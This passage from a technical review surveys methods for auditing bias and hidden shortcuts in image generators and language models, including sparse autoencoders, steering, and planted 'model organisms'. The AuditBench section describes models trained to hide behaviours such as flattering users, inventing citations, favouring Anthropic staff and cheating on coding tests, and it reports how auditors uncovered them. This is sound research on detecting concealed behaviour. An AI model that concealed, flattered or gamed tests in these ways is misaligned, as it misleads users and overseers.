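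Some search methods don't need labels. RAIGen, described earlier, ranks features by how rarely they are active. *SCALEX* (2025) groups pictures by their bottleneck activations, and its clusters include weddings, phone cases, bathrooms and basketball. Such clusters show which pictures the model represents similarly, but not which concept brings along which attribute, so an auditor would still have to suspect a particular shortcut and test for it.

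### Directions contaminated by the background

The simplest way to find a direction for an attribute is subtraction. *SCALEX* takes the bottleneck activations for "a portrait of a woman", subtracts those for "a portrait of a man" and adds the result to other pictures, which turned a king, a farmer and a scientist into women. Subtraction goes wrong if the two sets of pictures differ in anything besides gender. Suppose 60% of the women stand in kitchens and 10% of the men do. If the person and the background contribute separately to the activations, the direction is:

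direction = gender part + (0.60 − 0.10) × kitchen part

Adding this direction makes a person look more like a woman and also adds some kitchen features to the image. An auditor who sees kitchens appear might conclude that the model links women with kitchens, when the direction itself added them. A classifier can cause the same error. If kitchens help it recognise women in its training pictures, the attribution step will list a kitchen feature among the gender features. The audit's classifier has then learned a shortcut itself, like the image classifiers that identified birds by the water behind them.

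Shokrolahi, Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, argue that existing bottleneck methods have this flaw because they learn each attribute from the whole image. Many of these methods find a direction by giving the network prompts that omit the attribute and having it rebuild pictures that show it, so the direction has to supply whatever is missing. An ordinary loss counts errors equally across the picture, so if a face covers a fifth of it, four-fifths of the loss comes from the rest.

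Their remedy has one part for training and one for generation. During training, they suppress the attribute in the cross-attention layers and weaken the activations that arrive at the bottleneck, so that the new direction has to carry the attribute itself. They also weight the loss by position:

loss = sum over positions of weight × (correct value − predicted value)²

Shokrolahi and colleagues use larger weights where the attribute appears, such as on the face, so training rewards the direction less for reproducing the kitchen. During generation, they strengthen the low-frequency part of the bottleneck activations, which carries broad shapes and colours, to keep the background coherent. They report fairer output and more consistent backgrounds than earlier bottleneck methods. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (2025) takes a similar approach in the attention layers. It uses outlines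 of the people in the training pictures to confine a learned attribute to them, and penalises changes elsewhere.

Weighting by position works best for attributes with a location, such as a face, and less well for those that cover the whole picture, such as a visual style. Clothes and tools also fall inside the outline of a person, so a direction for "woman" could still include an apron. If an auditor wants to know whether a model puts women in kitchens, giving the background less weight during training discards some of the evidence. It would be safer to match the backgrounds by deriving the direction from images of women and men in the same rooms. The kitchen part then cancels out, so any kitchens that appear when the auditor adds the direction must come from the model.

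## Features inside language models

Sparse autoencoders break a language model's activations into features, as they do for an image generator. Text makes the features easier to inspect because an auditor can see exactly which words activate each one. Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* to study how two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, link a patient's race with crime, drugs and illness. They also changed the features they found to test whether the links affected the models' answers.

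### A race feature in hospital notes

They began with discharge summaries, the notes a hospital writes when a patient leaves. The patients had all given their race as Black or white. They ran each summary through the model and an autoencoder with about 16,000 features, and recorded each feature's highest value in the text. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's race from those values. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, so the classifier could not rely on explicit mentions alone.

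In both models, the classifier gave the most weight to a feature for the term "African-American". Alone, this feature separates Black patients' notes from white patients' notes only moderately. Given one randomly chosen note from each group, it ranks the Black patient's note higher 63% of the time in the 2B model and 72% in the 9B model, compared with 50% by chance. Explicit mentions of race could explain more of this separation than you would expect from the 4.3% figure. If a tenth of the patients were Black and every mention of race were in their notes, a feature that responded only to those mentions would score just over 71%.

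Some of the passages that activated the feature most strongly contained the words "Black" or "African-American", and others described conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as preterm labour. But the feature also responded to mentions of cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The examples for that feature included a patient who had been in jail for armed robbery and another whose son was in prison.

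### Why the overlap is not enough

A feature that responds to both "African-American" and "cocaine" suggests that the model infers race from drug use, but the feature might instead represent a broader theme, such as the subjects that news stories about Black Americans tend to cover. The autoencoder might also have merged two concepts that the model represents separately, because they often appeared together in the autoencoder's training text.

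Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, illustrate the problem with a translation model that must choose a gender for "the doctor" in Spanish, even if the English sentence gives no clue. Suppose that all the doctors in its training data are men and all the men are doctors, and that one neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. If the neuron represents "doctor", the model is basing gender on profession. If it represents "male", it is only expressing the person's gender, and its role in the choice is no sign of bias. Every training example fits both readings, so an auditor needs sentences about someone who is a man or a doctor but not both, such as a male nurse.

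Only an intervention can show whether the model uses such an inference, and each direction of the link needs its own test. Ahsan and Wallace tested both directions. They made a patient Black and checked whether the model predicted violence. They also mentioned cocaine and checked whether the model made the patient Black.

### Strengthening the feature

They gave the models 500 short accounts of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The answer had to start with the patient's race, followed by "Yes" or "No" and an explanation. They then repeated the question while strengthening the race feature:

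new value = old value + α × highest value of any feature for that text

They did the same with features for white patients.

| Model | Feature strengthened | Change in "Yes" answers | Answers that named that race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Black | +51 points | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | White | −1 point | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Black | +80 points | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | White | +9 points | 100% |

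This experiment, unlike the classifier, shows that the feature causally affects both the race the model outputs and its judgment of the patient.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Ahsan and Wallace chose the strength α on 100 separate accounts to produce the most "Yes" answers without making the text incoherent. The increases of 51 and 80 points are therefore closer to the feature's maximum effect than to the difference between a Black and a white patient in ordinary use. The feature also responds to mentions of jail and gunshot wounds, so strengthening it may have introduced the idea of violence directly. In the 9B model, the rise in "Yes" answers was slightly larger than the share of answers that named the patient as Black, so the model newly judged at least a few patients to be a risk without naming them as Black.

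The comparison with white patients is also imperfect. In the middle layers, the features for "white" responded to phrases such as "white blood cell", so Ahsan and Wallace had to use features from later layers, which leaves the model fewer layers in which to act on the change. A simpler check would be to write "African-American" or "white" into the same accounts and ask about belligerence again. Ahsan and Wallace report such swaps for other medical questions, but not for this one.

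None of the explanations in the steered answers contained words such as "African", "Black" or "racial". In one example, the model changed its answer to "Yes" and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. Ahsan and Wallace conclude that written reasoning can hide a model's reliance on race. That is a fair warning to doctors who read such explanations, but the experiment is a weak test of reasoning in general. The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, so the models were justifying answers they had already given. Also, if the feature introduced violence directly, race may not have been the reason the answers changed.

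### Removing the feature

To test the link in the other direction, Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to invent patients with a particular condition and state each patient's race. They picked conditions that strongly activated the feature and generated 500 patient descriptions for each. Then they set the feature to zero and generated new descriptions. For comparison, they left the feature unchanged and instructed the models to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes.

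| Condition | Model | Black patients, original | With the instruction | With the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

This is the study's best evidence that the models use the link, because the prompt named only the condition and the feature made a Black patient more likely. It is evidence of a default, not a shortcut, since no prompt asked for a white patient with a history of cocaine abuse. The experiment also lacks a useful control. The researchers replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which could change the output by itself. Reconstructing the activations with every feature left in place, or with an unrelated one removed, would show how much of the drop came from the race feature.

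Removing features did much less on realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace took real hospital notes, added either "African-American" or "white", and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions. They also used 100 pairs of invented cases in which every patient should have received pain medication. For each patient they took the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No", and then compared the two versions:

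gap = (Yes − No, Black patient) − (Yes − No, white patient)

The gap was largest for fibroids, at 0.51, which multiplies the odds of a "Yes" by about 1.7. On the other tasks, its size was between 0.15 and 0.20, which changes the odds by roughly 16% to 22%. The direction varied, with the 2B model more likely to give pain medication to Black patients and the 9B model less likely.

They then removed all the features they had identified as related to race, seven in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model. The gap shrank by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension, and didn't change on the other three tasks. Removing race features from five consecutive layers at once was no better. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tasks, although for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and made "Yes" more likely for white patients.

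These notes stated the patient's race outright, and the features respond to exactly those words, yet removing those features left most of the gap. Race must therefore have affected the answer in other ways. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex tasks, race is spread over many features and mixed with clinical concepts. If so, removing it could also remove medical information that the model needs. Ahsan and Wallace may also have missed some race features because they selected features by their labels.

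### Bias scores from concept directions

Finding the race feature required a large set of patient records with known races. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, developed a score called BiasLens that needs no such collection. The auditor names a target concept, such as "doctor", and two reference concepts, such as "male" and "female". The rest is automatic:

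1. GPT-4o writes 150 short sentences about each concept. At every layer of the model, a linear classifier learns to distinguish their activations from those of 150 random sentences from the web, which gives a direction for the concept.
2. The model reads a neutral phrase, such as "Identified as", while the method pushes its activations along that direction until the classifiers are 99.9% sure the concept is present.
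3. A sparse autoencoder encodes the final layer's activations before and after the push. After rescaling, the difference between the two becomes the concept's vector.
4. The score compares the vectors by cosine similarity:

score = | similarity(doctor, male) − similarity(doctor, female) |

If "doctor" has a similarity of 0.6 with "male" and 0.4 with "female", the score is 0.2. Swapping the two similarities gives the same score, so the score measures how much more closely the word is associated with one gender than the other, but not which gender.

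Gao and colleagues checked whether the score ranks concepts in the same order as existing measures. Four of these describe how a model classifies reviews as positive or negative, and their target concepts are six topics such as food, service and music. The other two concern gender and occupations. One compares the model's internal vectors for sentences, and the other compares the probabilities it assigns to matching sentences about men and women. In the table, 1 means the same ranking and −1 means the reverse.

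| Existing measure | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap between groups of reviews | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Gap in recognising positive reviews | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| Sensitivity to a change of sentiment | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Difference in overall predictions | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Sentence vectors, occupations | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Sentence likelihood, occupations | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

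The paper's summary cites correlations above 0.85, but only four of the 18 are that high. The twelve results in the first four rows are each based on only six topics. With six topics, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to pass the usual 5% threshold. Five of the twelve do, but one of those is −0.94, meaning BiasLens ranked the topics in almost exactly the reverse order.

For the sentence vectors, Gao and colleagues kept only occupations with a statistically significant gender bias, but their test counted only bias towards men as significant, so it excluded nurses, receptionists and housekeepers. On Gemma 2 2B, the five occupations with the strongest gender associations on the existing measure were receptionist, housekeeper, teacher, nurse and hairdresser. All five have BiasLens scores below the median for the 40 occupations, so the correlation of 0.79 would probably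 be much lower if they were included. On Llama, almost every occupation scored 0 or 0.004, which leaves very little to rank.

They also applied the score to medicine. In Gemma 2 2B, the contrast between male and female scored up to 0.117 and the contrast between public and private insurance up to 0.113. The contrast between white and Black never exceeded 0.032, although Ahsan and Wallace found racial associations in a version of the same model. The target concepts were broad, such as illness, pain and surgery, so a low score for "illness" is weak evidence about whether the model associates race with narrower concepts such as cocaine abuse or fibroids.

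BiasLens takes less than ten minutes to process a new set of three concepts, so it could help an auditor decide what to investigate. Someone still has to name the concepts, and even a high score is evidence only of an association.

### Labels that mislead

People usually find features by their short labels, which another language model writes from examples of text that activate each feature. Public labels for Gemma's features come mostly from general text. When Ahsan and Wallace ran hospital notes through the 2B model, a feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" often responded to heart-valve replacements. A feature labeled as highway development responded to "bypass" and other blood-flow terms, and one labeled as stock management responded to appointments and discharges.

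The labels had some basis. The vehicle feature responds to sentences about replacing parts, which in general text are often machine parts. Its label described those examples but missed the wider idea of replacement, so an auditor who searched the labels for "surgery" would not have found the feature.

Ahsan and Wallace had Llama 3.1 70B write new labels for the features, giving it ten passages from hospital notes that activated each feature and ten that didn't. The new labels fit the notes better but still contained mistakes. One described patients who were Russian or spoke Russian, but the feature responded to ethnicity in general. The researchers caught this mistake by checking the features whose labels mentioned race or ethnicity, so they would have missed a race feature whose label described something else.

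### Features that miss their own concept

A correctly labeled feature may not activate every time its concept appears. A feature for mathematics, for example, may stay inactive on some algebra passages because a narrower algebra feature activates instead. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features miss such cases. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a feature and had the model write ten similar ones. They define the feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages that also activated it.

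In an autoencoder with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, researchers found 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of how easily a language model can interpret them. Of these, 82 (about 6%) responded to no more than half of the new passages written to imitate the originals that activated them, and 23 responded to no more than a fifth. Poor imitations don't explain this, because people who compared 62 of the failed passages with the originals judged 79% indistinguishable, close to the 83% for new passages that did activate the feature.

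Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. An auditor who wants more specific features therefore also gets features that miss more relevant cases. These averages may overstate the features' sensitivity, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that needed a long context. In the largest autoencoders, these filters removed 79% of the features.

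The race feature came from a much smaller autoencoder, so it may have fewer gaps. Still, a feature that responds to "incarceration" but not to "prison" isn't good evidence that the model links race with only one of them. Such gaps are also another reason information about race can survive an ablation, since removing a feature has no effect on a passage where it was already inactive.

### Weak transfer to new data

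In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether a feature that works on one dataset also works on others. They looked for features in Gemma 2 that show whether the model has enough information to answer a question. On the passages and questions they used for the search, the best features were right about 80% of the time, compared with about 90% for a linear classifier that used all the activations.

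The same features had mixed results on other kinds of question. Several did well when the model had to complete equations, some of which contained a variable with no given value. A few also worked on questions about celebrities, where the linear classifier did badly, but the features did poorly on yes-or-no questions. Combining several features improved the results on the original data but did not beat the best single feature on the other questions.

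Good features for some of the other datasets existed, but the search on the original data hadn't selected them. A feature that fails on new text therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. This is a reason to repeat the clinical study's search elsewhere, because all its notes came from one hospital in Boston. Lee and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion from similar evidence. They rate sparse autoencoders as failing on reproducibility, and as only possibly able to support falsifiable claims or predictions of new behaviour.

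### Turning activations into sentences

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary language instead of listing features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed at Anthropic. It uses two copies of the language model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The pair is trained to make the reconstruction accurate. The descriptions can include traits the model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation, so an auditor might learn of an association without first training a classifier for it.

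The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. This is a particular risk when auditing for shortcuts, because the describing model starts as a copy of the audited model and probably shares its associations. If it describes an engineer as a man, the original activation may have contained "man", or the describing model may have added it. Changing the supposed gender in the activation and checking the output would help show which happened.

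Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had also shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One reason for Anthropic's shift is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text reveals less about how they reached an answer. According to Lindsey, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. The team also investigates cases in which models misbehaved, where the explanation often depends on what the model was representing internally when it acted.

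## Sampling and internal audits compared on the same models

The sampling audits and internal-feature audits described so far mostly examined different models, so they can't show which approach finds more. Three studies from 2026 used both approaches on the same language models and got conflicting results. Steering revealed a dependence on gender and race that some swap tests missed. Internal tools helped an auditor find one planted shortcut but hindered the search for another. On models with hidden behaviours, the best prompting tools outperformed every internal tool.

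### Steering along a gender or race direction

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) compares swap tests, which change the prompt, with a *sensitivity audit*, which keeps the prompt neutral and changes the model's activations. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and made four simulated decisions: whether to convict a defendant, how to rate a loan applicant, whether to admit a student and how to answer a medical exam question.

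The sensitivity audit needs a direction for each attribute. For gender, they ran each model on sentences containing gender stereotypes and weighted every sentence by how strongly the model itself associated it with women or men. For race, they used texts in African American and mainstream white English. They then steered each test case:

steered activation = activation − its existing gender component + λ × gender direction

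The subtraction puts every case at the same neutral point. The setting λ then runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. The sensitivity score is the slope of a line fitted to the model's outputs at those settings.

Suppose a model gives an applicant a 42% chance of being a bad credit risk at λ = −1, 40% at 0 and 38% at 1. The slope is −2 points per unit of λ. A swap test compares the two ends, so it would report −4 points. A sensitivity score defined this way therefore needs doubling before its size is compared with a swap test's result.

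On admissions and medical questions, both methods found little bias, with differences below one point for most models. This is some reassurance that steering doesn't find bias on every task. The loan task used 1,000 applicant profiles. In the table, a negative number means the model rated women as bad risks less often than men.

| Model | "Female" and "male" swapped | Strongly gendered names swapped | Sensitivity score |
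|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, finance version | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

For Llama 3.1, swapping the gender label made almost no difference, while steering had a clear effect. One objection is that people who use a loan model don't set its activations by hand. If no real loan application puts the network in the steered state, the score may measure a bias that no applicant would encounter.

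Cyberey and colleagues answer this mainly with the names column. They replaced the gender label with first names that, according to US birth records, are given almost entirely to girls or to boys. In all four models, these ordinary prompts produced effects in the same direction as steering, even in the finance model, where the gender label's effect had gone the other way. So for loans, steering did reveal an effect that an applicant could encounter. However, the effect depended heavily on the choice of names. When the researchers relaxed the cut-offs to include names given to the other gender up to 10% of the time, Llama 3.1's difference shrank from −4.3 to −1.3.

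They also checked whether steering disturbed the rest of the decision. For each variable, such as credit history, they calculated the share of the output's variation that the variable explained by itself. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. This check could miss some disturbances. If the gender direction also contained a little trustworthiness, for example, steering might lower every applicant's estimated risk by the same amount, leaving all the shares unchanged.

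The courtroom task is harder to interpret. The only evidence against the defendant was a sentence they had spoken or written in one of the two dialects. Positive numbers here mean more convictions for Black defendants. The last two columns use race directions from different collections of text.

| Model | Dialect swapped | Race stated | Sensitivity, dialect texts | Sensitivity, identity texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
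| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 |
| Saul 7B, a legal model | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 | +4.6 |

Swapping dialects made little difference, but stating the defendant's race had a large effect in the opposite direction from steering. All four models convicted less often when the prompt said the defendant was Black. The models may overcorrect when a prompt mentions race openly, much as other models reject stereotypes in direct questions but reproduce them in stories. Cyberey and colleagues note that the models often associated a sentence with a different group than the one it was labeled with. That could explain why dialect had a weak effect, but not why stating the race had the opposite effect from steering.

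They see support for steering in the agreement between the two race directions, which gave the same sign in almost every case. For three of the models, the sizes agree too. But the most striking figure, 19.7 for the legal model, falls to 4.6 with the other direction, which came from a different layer. The check with names covered only the loan task, so no change to a prompt has confirmed the steering result on convictions. The dialect swap is more direct evidence for somebody deciding whether to let a model read real transcripts.

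### Planted shortcuts in medical answers

Cyberey and colleagues knew which attributes they wanted to test. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, tested whether an auditor could discover an attribute it hadn't been told about. A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known fault. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to take one of three shortcuts on multiple-choice medical questions:

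- If the patient is a woman, diagnose rheumatoid arthritis.
- If the patient is young, choose the most aggressive treatment.
- If the patient is Asian, choose a low dose.

Of 603 versions, 163 had learned their shortcut well enough to audit. For age and race shortcuts, a version qualified if it chose the planted answer for at least 60% of patients in the group and at most 30% of otherwise identical patients outside it. The models pick from a list of answers, so these shortcuts resemble a classifier's more than a generator's, but the search for them works the same way.

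The auditor was another language model, Gemma 4 31B. It was told that it was examining a medical model that might be biased. It saw ten of the model's answers, could question the model for up to 15 turns, and then described any bias it had found. A third model scored that description from 1 to 5. In some runs the auditor also had one of three tools that worked on the medical model's activations. A sparse autoencoder listed active features, with labels written from hospital notes. The *Jacobian lens* listed words that the activations made more likely later in the network. *Honesty steering* shifted the activations in a direction associated with honest answers and showed the auditor the steered and unsteered replies together.

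The auditor found the race shortcut most easily and the age shortcut least easily. All three internal tools raised the score for race, but they helped least with age, where honesty steering lowered the score by 0.21 points.

The models' written reasoning explains much of the ranking. Wang and colleagues had trained them only to pick answers, then asked them to reason step by step. When a model took its shortcut, the reasoning openly relied on the patient's race 79% of the time, on gender 44% and on age only 9%. Across the 163 versions, the rate at which a model's reasoning disclosed its bias had a correlation of 0.79 with the auditor's score from outputs alone. (That figure pools all three shortcuts, so the differences between them may account for much of it.)

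The same kind of help improved one audit and misled another. In the first, a model had chosen the smallest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man, and the Jacobian lens listed "Asians", "ethnicity", "minimal" and "smaller". The auditor could now name underdosing, which raised its average score for that model from 3.44 to 4.44. In the second, a question about a young patient mentioned the drug valproic acid, and the steered reply invented a prescription for lithium. The auditor decided that the model linked bipolar disorder with lithium and spent an entire run on that idea. It never tested age in the steered runs, and the score fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

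The auditor also stopped early, using an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns when it had only outputs. If it had suspected age, checking would have taken only about 42 questions with a young patient and 42 with an older one, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 60% and 30%. Every version in the audit had a planted bias, so the scores don't measure how often this auditor would report a bias in an unbiased model.

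### Hidden behaviours in AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave the auditor even less information. Their 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, each have one of 14 hidden behaviours that they don't admit to when asked directly. Most of the behaviours, such as flattering the user and inventing citations, aren't shortcuts. The closest to a shortcut is giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic while behaving normally with everyone else.

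The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, a second language model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The advantage disappeared when the auditor wrote the openings itself, so the gain came from the variety of the automatically generated openings.

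Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, and honesty steering cut the success rate to 22.3%. But a tool that helps little on average can still be useful on a particular model. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features concerned regulation and criticism of government. However, the auditor succeeded in 15 runs with each of two prompting tools.

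The auditor uncovered one model's favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers by having the model write the user's side of a conversation. No internal tool helped. The model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, which gave the auditor the idea of comparing the model's feedback to people from different companies. The auditor then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

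Sheshadri and colleagues found that even tools that revealed relevant evidence often failed to improve the audit. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the auditor never tried it. Honesty steering was distracting because models under it often confessed to faults they didn't have. The auditor also sometimes failed to form the right hypothesis from good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the specific tests. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

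### Why the studies disagree

The results disagree partly because the studies test different things. A sensitivity audit starts with a known attribute, such as gender or race, and measures how much it matters. The other two studies test discovery, where most of the difficulty is thinking of the attribute in the first place. Steering toward "feminine" would probably have exposed the arthritis shortcut quickly, but only to an auditor who already suspected gender.

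The studies also differ in whether researchers planted the fault. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested internal tools on behaviours that arose naturally. They ran ordinary user prompts through several models, had another model pick out odd responses, and then edited the prompts to find the cause. One case was very close to a shortcut in the sense used here. When asked to convert code to MATLAB, a model replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It also plotted sine waves for other MATLAB prompts but never for R or JavaScript prompts, which serve as the control.

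The researchers turned such experiments into a test. A predictor read a conversation and a proposed edit, then judged whether the edit would change the behaviour. Edits labelled as changing the behaviour had shifted its rate by at least 50 percentage points, and those labelled as not changing it by at most 15. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, did no better with a sparse autoencoder than with the conversation alone. Two tools that describe activations in sentences didn't help either: natural language autoencoders and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave the same result.

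Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because a planted behaviour often leaves a trace unrelated to the prompt, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as the word "MATLAB", so an auditor would expect to find it in the activations. The tools' output generally described both the cause and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's output included the causal link between them for only 0.6% of the true edits. This is a serious weakness, because a shortcut is a link of that kind. The test excluded steering, because changing the activations is close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to predict. The result therefore counts against reading activations, but not against sensitivity audits.

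The way a habit is planted also affects how easy it is to detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in small models with about a billion parameters: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them until the models showed each habit about equally often. Even so, activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average in models trained on it directly, 16.3% in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers, and 10.8% in models that had it mixed into one stage of their original training, which is closer to how a natural habit would develop.

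Most of those results also relied on comparing the trained model with a version from before the habit was planted. Someone auditing a natural shortcut rarely has such a version, because the shortcut probably formed early in training, as it did in the models trained on coloured digits.

Success on AuditBench also varied widely between models. Averaged over the tools, it ranged from 22.2% on the hardest group of models to 51.3% on the easiest, and models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than those that had learned it from example conversations. In the medical study, the effect of training had no consistent direction. The Jacobian lens revealed more in versions with the race shortcut if they had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less in versions with the gender shortcut if they had stayed better at general conversation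 (−0.40).

Planting a shortcut carelessly can also make sampling look worse than it is. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted simple decision rules in language models and controlled whether each model explained its decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting did at least as well as every internal tool. This agrees with the medical study, where audits based on outputs worked best on models that disclosed their reasons. But when Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 of the *Pando* models, they found that training on one-word answers had damaged the models' ability to reason in writing. One model gave no reason when asked why it recommended a car. An auditor restricted to outputs will do badly on such a model, but we can infer little from that about auditing models that can still explain themselves.

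### A partial equivalent for image generators

All of these comparisons concern language models. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2025) comes close to such a comparison for image generators, but its method combines the two kinds of audit. A language model writes a prompt word by word, without mentioning gender or race. Meanwhile, simple classifiers use the image model's activations to estimate how likely the picture is to show, for example, a man. The search keeps wordings that raise this estimate and still sound natural. The researchers then generate ten pictures from each finished prompt and count the people, as in any sampling audit.

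The search was run on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on two versions corrected for bias, one with a retrained text encoder and the other with DiffLens, which adjusts sparse-autoencoder features during generation. The comparison prompts were a standard handwritten set and a set of subtly biased prompts that the same language model wrote without access to activations. The table shows the percentage of pictures with the gender the search targeted.

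| Model and target | Handwritten prompts | Language model alone | Guided by activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, men | 53% | 85% | 91% |
| Original, women | 47% | 46% | 66% |
| Retrained text encoder, men | 49% | 73% | 76% |
| Retrained text encoder, women | 51% | 41% | 42% |
| DiffLens, men | 31% | 46% | 67% |
| DiffLens, women | 69% | 65% | 71% |

The model with the retrained encoder looked balanced on the handwritten prompts, but other prompts still produced mostly men. Internal access barely helped find them. The language model alone reached 73% men, and adding the activations raised this by three points, which is within the margin of error. The activations helped much more in finding prompts that produced women in the original model and men in the DiffLens version. They also raised the share of Black people in the original model's pictures from 5% to 27%, but did not change it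 with DiffLens.

Some of the skew comes from the prompts. Plitsis and colleagues removed prompts that revealed gender through a pronoun or a name, but one of their examples describes an engineer serving cake in a red dress with a pearl. A picture of a woman is unsurprising given that description, and is little evidence of how the model draws engineers. Other discoveries are more informative. For example, adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. The study included no override tests, so it measured only defaults.

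### Matching the method to the problem

A filter that rewrites prompts or blocks some outputs can hide a binding that the model still has. An auditor who has the weights can usually run the model without the filter and sample its outputs, without needing internal tools. Internal tools have a clearer advantage when the correction is part of the model itself, as in the two corrected versions of Stable Diffusion, though even there better prompts exposed much of the remaining bias.

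The table compares the main methods. None of the studies above tested such filters, and none ran override tests and internal tools on the same models, so the entries in those two columns are inferences from how the methods work.

| Method | Common defaults | Rare bindings | Failed overrides | Bindings hidden by a filter | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting outputs from open prompts | Detects them and estimates their rate | Misses most of them unless the sample is very large | Misses them | Misses them if the filter changes what the auditor sees | Outputs, a way to label the attribute, a reference distribution |
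| Override test | Misses them, because the prompt names the attribute | Detects one if the auditor already suspects that pair | Detects them | Misses them if the filter blocks or repairs the failures | A suspected pair and a comparable concept as a control |
| Automated prompt search | Detects many | Can find the wording that triggers one | Detects them only if the search includes explicit requests | Can find prompts that the filter doesn't cover | Many queries, a second model, fresh outputs to weed out false alarms |
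| Reading activations | May suggest the attribute but not its rate | May suggest one if its feature is active on the chosen inputs | Misses them, because a concept can be active whether or not the request succeeds | May reveal a concept that the filter removes from the output | Access to activations, accurate labels or descriptions |
| Steering and ablation | Can confirm a suspected cause | Can test a suspected link without waiting for it to appear | Can help explain a failure that an override test has found | Can show that the model still depends on the attribute | The ability to change activations, a clean direction, control interventions |
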